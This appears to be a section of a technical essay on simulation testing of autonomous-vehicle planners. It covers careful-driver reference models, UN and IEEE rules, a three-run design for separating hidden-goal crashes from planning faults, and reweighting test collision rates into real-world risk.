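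Because the reference driver can't steer away, 88.7% is a minimum for the share of collisions that some driver could have avoided. The restriction probably matters most at roundabouts, where the share was only 57.5%. The reference driver also follows the planner's path, so it can slow down during a bad lane change but can't avoid making it.

### Which careful driver?

The main reference driver in CARS comes from *UN Regulation No. 157*, UNECE's rules for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts international work on vehicle rules.) An annex to the regulation divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones by simulating a "competent and careful human driver", and it includes two models of that driver.

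Model 1 assumes another car is staying in its lane until the car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. The modelled driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach about 0.77 g. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, braking starts about 1.5 seconds after the lane change does. At 60 km/h, the modelled driver covers 25 m in that time. In effect, the model assumes the other driver intends to stay in lane and drops that assumption only after a fixed delay. Model 2, which CARS uses, brakes in proportion to the risk and can start gently and early.

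*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compares both models with human drivers in 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in front of the driver. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American study that filmed more than 3,000 volunteers' driving over two years. Model 1 generally braked later than the drivers did and crashed in three cases. Under that model, those three crashes would count as unpreventable, even though the real drivers avoided them. Model 2 braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

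Choosing near-crashes guarantees that every human driver avoided a collision, which makes the models look somewhat worse by comparison. But only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew the cases were crashes. The findings also fit the spread in the CARS results, where model 2, which brakes early, avoided 88.7% of collisions and a Japanese model closely related to model 1 avoided 79.7%. Whether a collision counts against the planner therefore depends partly on which model of a careful driver the tester picks.

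Neither model suits the crashes that Mondelli and colleagues found. The annex covers cases in which the tested vehicle stays in its lane and another car cuts in, brakes, or leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. Their planner was changing lanes. A careful driver would first check whether anyone was coming up from behind, but model 2 reacts to a car cutting in only once that car is fully ahead and travelling more slowly.

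### Running the same scene three times

Comparing the planner with a reference driver shows whether someone else would have braked in time, but not whether the planner crashed because it didn't know the other car's goal. To find out, engineers could run each dangerous scene three times, with the same starting positions, random numbers and goal for the other car. The planner is given that goal in the first run but not in the second. In the third, a careful reference driver replaces the planner and doesn't know the goal either.

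| Planner told the goal | Planner not told | Careful driver not told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids | Collides | Avoids | The planner predicted badly or left too little room for doubt, so the collision counts against it |
| Avoids | Collides | Collides | The hidden goal caused the crash, but a careful driver would have crashed too |
| Collides | Collides | Avoids | The planner is at fault, but for its planning or control and not for a wrong belief |
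| Collides | Collides | Collides | The crash was unavoidable from that start, or the simulated driver caused it |

Soltanian and Zhang compared cars that knew each other's private parameters with cars that didn't, and Xiao and colleagues compared a planner with careful drivers. Combining the two comparisons in one test would distinguish hazards caused by hidden goals from those caused by ordinary bad driving, which a collision count alone can't do.

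The planner needs the other driver's goal in a form it can use. The planner that Mondelli and colleagues tested has no input for a goal, so engineers would have to replace its forecast with a path to the goal, including the arrival time. They would need access to the planner's code to do this, whereas the ordinary goal search doesn't require that access.

The reference driver should also take over at the start of the scene. Suppose both cars are doing 15 m/s and the one in front brakes at 1 g, stopping in about 11.5 m. With model 1's delays and braking, a driver behind needs about 37 m to stop. A driver who started two seconds back has 41.5 m and stops in time, while one who started one second back has 26.5 m and doesn't. If the reference driver takes over only after the planner has squeezed in one second behind the other car, the reference driver will crash too, and the planner's crash will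 wrongly be excused.

The same starting position can also lead, by chance, to a near miss in one run and a crash in the next, so it would be safer to repeat each of the three runs perhaps twenty times, with new random numbers, and compare collision rates. Even then, the third column can remain open to argument. In the Cruise crash, software given the information that the oncoming car was going straight would surely have waited, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a careful driver without that information would also have waited.

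### What may a planner assume about other drivers?

A planner has to rule out some behaviour by other road users, or it will never pull out. *Overview of P2846* (2022), from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives the example of road users who could, in principle, suddenly jump sideways into the road. IEEE's standard 2846 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that designers have to consider when they build safety models for automated vehicles. A companion guide (IEEE, 2024) covers how to choose values for these assumptions in a given situation and update them as it develops.

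Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the assumptions as *kinematic bounds*, which are limits on movement such as a maximum braking rate. The standard doesn't list goals, but reaching a position by a deadline requires a certain movement. A car travelling at 15 m/s that must stop within 15 m has to brake at 7.5 m/s² or more. Model 2 in the UN regulation assumes that other cars brake at no more than 7 m/s², so this goal falls just outside its limits. Stopping within 20 m requires only about 5.6 m/s², so that goal falls inside them. Engineers could draw these limits on the map as a boundary around the permitted goals.

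Limits on movement aren't enough to decide whether a goal is foreseeable, because that also depends on how often drivers in a given lane have it. Going straight on from a right-turn lane, for example, takes no unusual braking or steering, so no such limit would exclude it, but a planner could give it almost no probability.

The UN's newer rules, adopted in June 2026, are the first global rules for automated driving systems and require them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Instead of setting numerical thresholds, the draft requires a manufacturer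 to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and to show that any simulations it relies on are credible.

The rules leave open how to define a careful driver. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They could use a reference driver or another approach, and regulators wouldn't presume that either is better. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document submitted for a UN meeting in November 2026 and a new task force on exchanging information about scenarios. For now, manufacturers have a lot of freedom to decide which goals make a fair test, and regulators will have to judge their arguments without a set numerical threshold.

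### Should tests go beyond foreseeable behaviour?

One reason to test goals outside the limits is that real drivers ignore those limits. Automated vehicles also have to reduce the severity of crashes they can't avoid, and engineers can check this only by simulating such crashes. Uber's software in Tempe was not designed to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact, and a test of only avoidable collisions might never have revealed that. Under UN Regulation No. 157, automated systems are also expected to prevent some crashes that a careful human couldn't. A test that stops at the limit also can't distinguish a planner that copes a little beyond it from one that fails immediately.

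The main argument against counting collisions caused by other drivers' extreme behaviour is that engineers tend to fix whatever a test penalises, and a planner tuned for extreme behaviour may drive worse in normal traffic, as happened with the one Rempe and colleagues tuned. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) describes how an automated vehicle's caution can mislead other drivers about what it will do. An automated vehicle is turning left behind another car. When that car brakes, the automated vehicle brakes suddenly to keep its safe distance. An oncoming driver, who didn't expect it to stop in the middle of the turn, hits it.

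Learned simulators are also least reliable far from their training data, so a crash produced by an extreme goal may reflect simulator error more than a fault in the planner. A sensible compromise is to report results within and beyond the limits separately. Within the limits, a collision that a careful driver would have avoided is a failure. Beyond them, the impact speed is more useful than a pass or fail, and engineers should accept a change that lowers it only if the planner still drives as well in ordinary traffic.

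### Why a collision rate in a test is not a risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous goals for another car fill 20% of the test area. The planner crashes 60% of the time when the other car heads for one of them, and never otherwise. If the test spreads the goals evenly over the area, the collision rate is 20% × 60%, or 12%. But if real drivers choose the dangerous goals in only 0.5% of such encounters, the real rate is 0.5% × 60%, or 0.3%, so the test overstates it by a factor of forty. A search that spends half its runs on the dangerous goals would produce a collision rate of 30% for the same planner.

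Testers can correct for this by reweighting, which gives each run a weight that reflects how common its goal is on the road:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(g_i)}{q(g_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $g_i$ is the goal in run $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the run ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. The test picks goals with probability density $q$, and real drivers have them with density $p$. In the example, each dangerous goal gets a weight of 0.5/20, or 0.025. A thousand evenly spread runs produce about 120 collisions, and 120 × 0.025 / 1,000 gives 0.3%, the real rate.

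If goals were drawn at their real frequencies, a thousand runs would produce about three collisions, too few for a good estimate. It would take about 45,000 such runs to match the precision of the thousand reweighted ones.

The formula doesn't work directly on the results of a Bayesian search, because the search picks each goal by a fixed rule, without any known probability $q$. Testers can instead use the search only to find the dangerous areas, then draw new goals at random, with extra ones from those areas, and weight the results. Some of the new goals must come from apparently safe areas. If the "safe" goals in the example led to a crash once in a thousand runs, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to the real risk, a quarter of the total. An evenly spread test of a thousand runs would probably contain one such crash or none.

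Estimating $p$ is harder. Testers need to know how often drivers in the same position, at a similar speed and on a similar road, head for each spot, and how soon they get there. A goal that occurs in 0.5% of encounters turns up about 25 times in 5,000 recordings, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly a fifth. Few junctions and lane layouts are likely to have 5,000 comparable recordings, so testers would have to pool data from similar places and assume that drivers behave alike there.

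Recordings also show where drivers ended up, which isn't always where they wanted to go. A driver who gave up on a lane change because somebody was in the way looks the same as one who never wanted to change lanes. The data therefore undercount the goals that conflict with other cars, which are the ones a tester most needs to count.

An error in $p$ causes a proportional error in the estimated collision rate. If the dangerous goals occur in 1% of encounters instead of 0.5%, the real collision rate is 0.6%, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes sampling uncertainty, which more runs can reduce, from modelling uncertainty, which only a better model can reduce. The 60% is also a modelling assumption, since it depends on whether simulated drivers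 brake or swerve as people would.

Even if 0.3% is correct, it is a rate per encounter. If the vehicle meets this situation once every 1,000 km, it would crash three times per million kilometres in this situation alone, and a tester still has to add the crashes from other situations and account for how severe they are. Mondelli and colleagues' collision rates are useful for finding faults and comparing planners on the same scenes, but not for estimating how often the planner would crash on a real motorway.

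### Hazards that don't come from hidden goals

Drunk, distracted and panicking drivers can be dangerous whatever their goals. Mondelli and colleagues suggest covering them, and behaviour outside the training data, by combining learned simulators with *behavioural models*, which use explicit rules for how people perceive and react.

Distraction looks like the easiest place to start. ProSim's agents update their plans once a second, so a tester could make a driver skip two updates, as if looking at a phone, and react late. The search would then cover four numbers, two for the driver's goal and two for when and how long the driver looks away, which is still few enough for Bayesian optimisation. Varying goals and distraction together might also find crashes that varying either alone would miss, such as when a driver glances down just as the ego vehicle begins an unexpected lane change. Testers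 could take realistic glance times from SHRP2, whose cars had a camera facing the driver.

Drunk driving is harder to model because alcohol affects many things, including steering, speed and judgement of risk. A single reaction-time setting wouldn't capture all of these effects, and volunteers who know they are being filmed probably drive drunk less often than other people. Panic may be even harder to model, since simulator studies of head-on conflicts show that even alert drivers respond in very different ways when they can't tell where the other car is going.

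Combining the two kinds of model may also leave the learned driver in a situation that no recorded driver was ever in, such as a gap of 3 m at 15 m/s. Lu and colleagues built crash-data agents that switch between two models partway through a scene, so switching is technically possible. But testers would also need to compare what happens after the switch with recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. They could use SHRP2, which contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes according to a European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, though few of these will match any particular scene.

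The proposal is therefore reasonable, but Mondelli and colleagues offer it as future work and give no design or results. Its value would depend largely on separating the causes of crashes. If a simulated driver can have an unexpected goal, a long glance away and a slow reaction, the tester should record which were present in each crash and rerun the scene, removing one at a time. Otherwise a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone could be counted as evidence about hidden goals.

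Even a combined simulator would leave out perception failures. In the goal search, the planner receives the true position of every car, so a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying what it detected, can't occur. Testing for perception failures requires simulated sensor data or real vehicles on a track.
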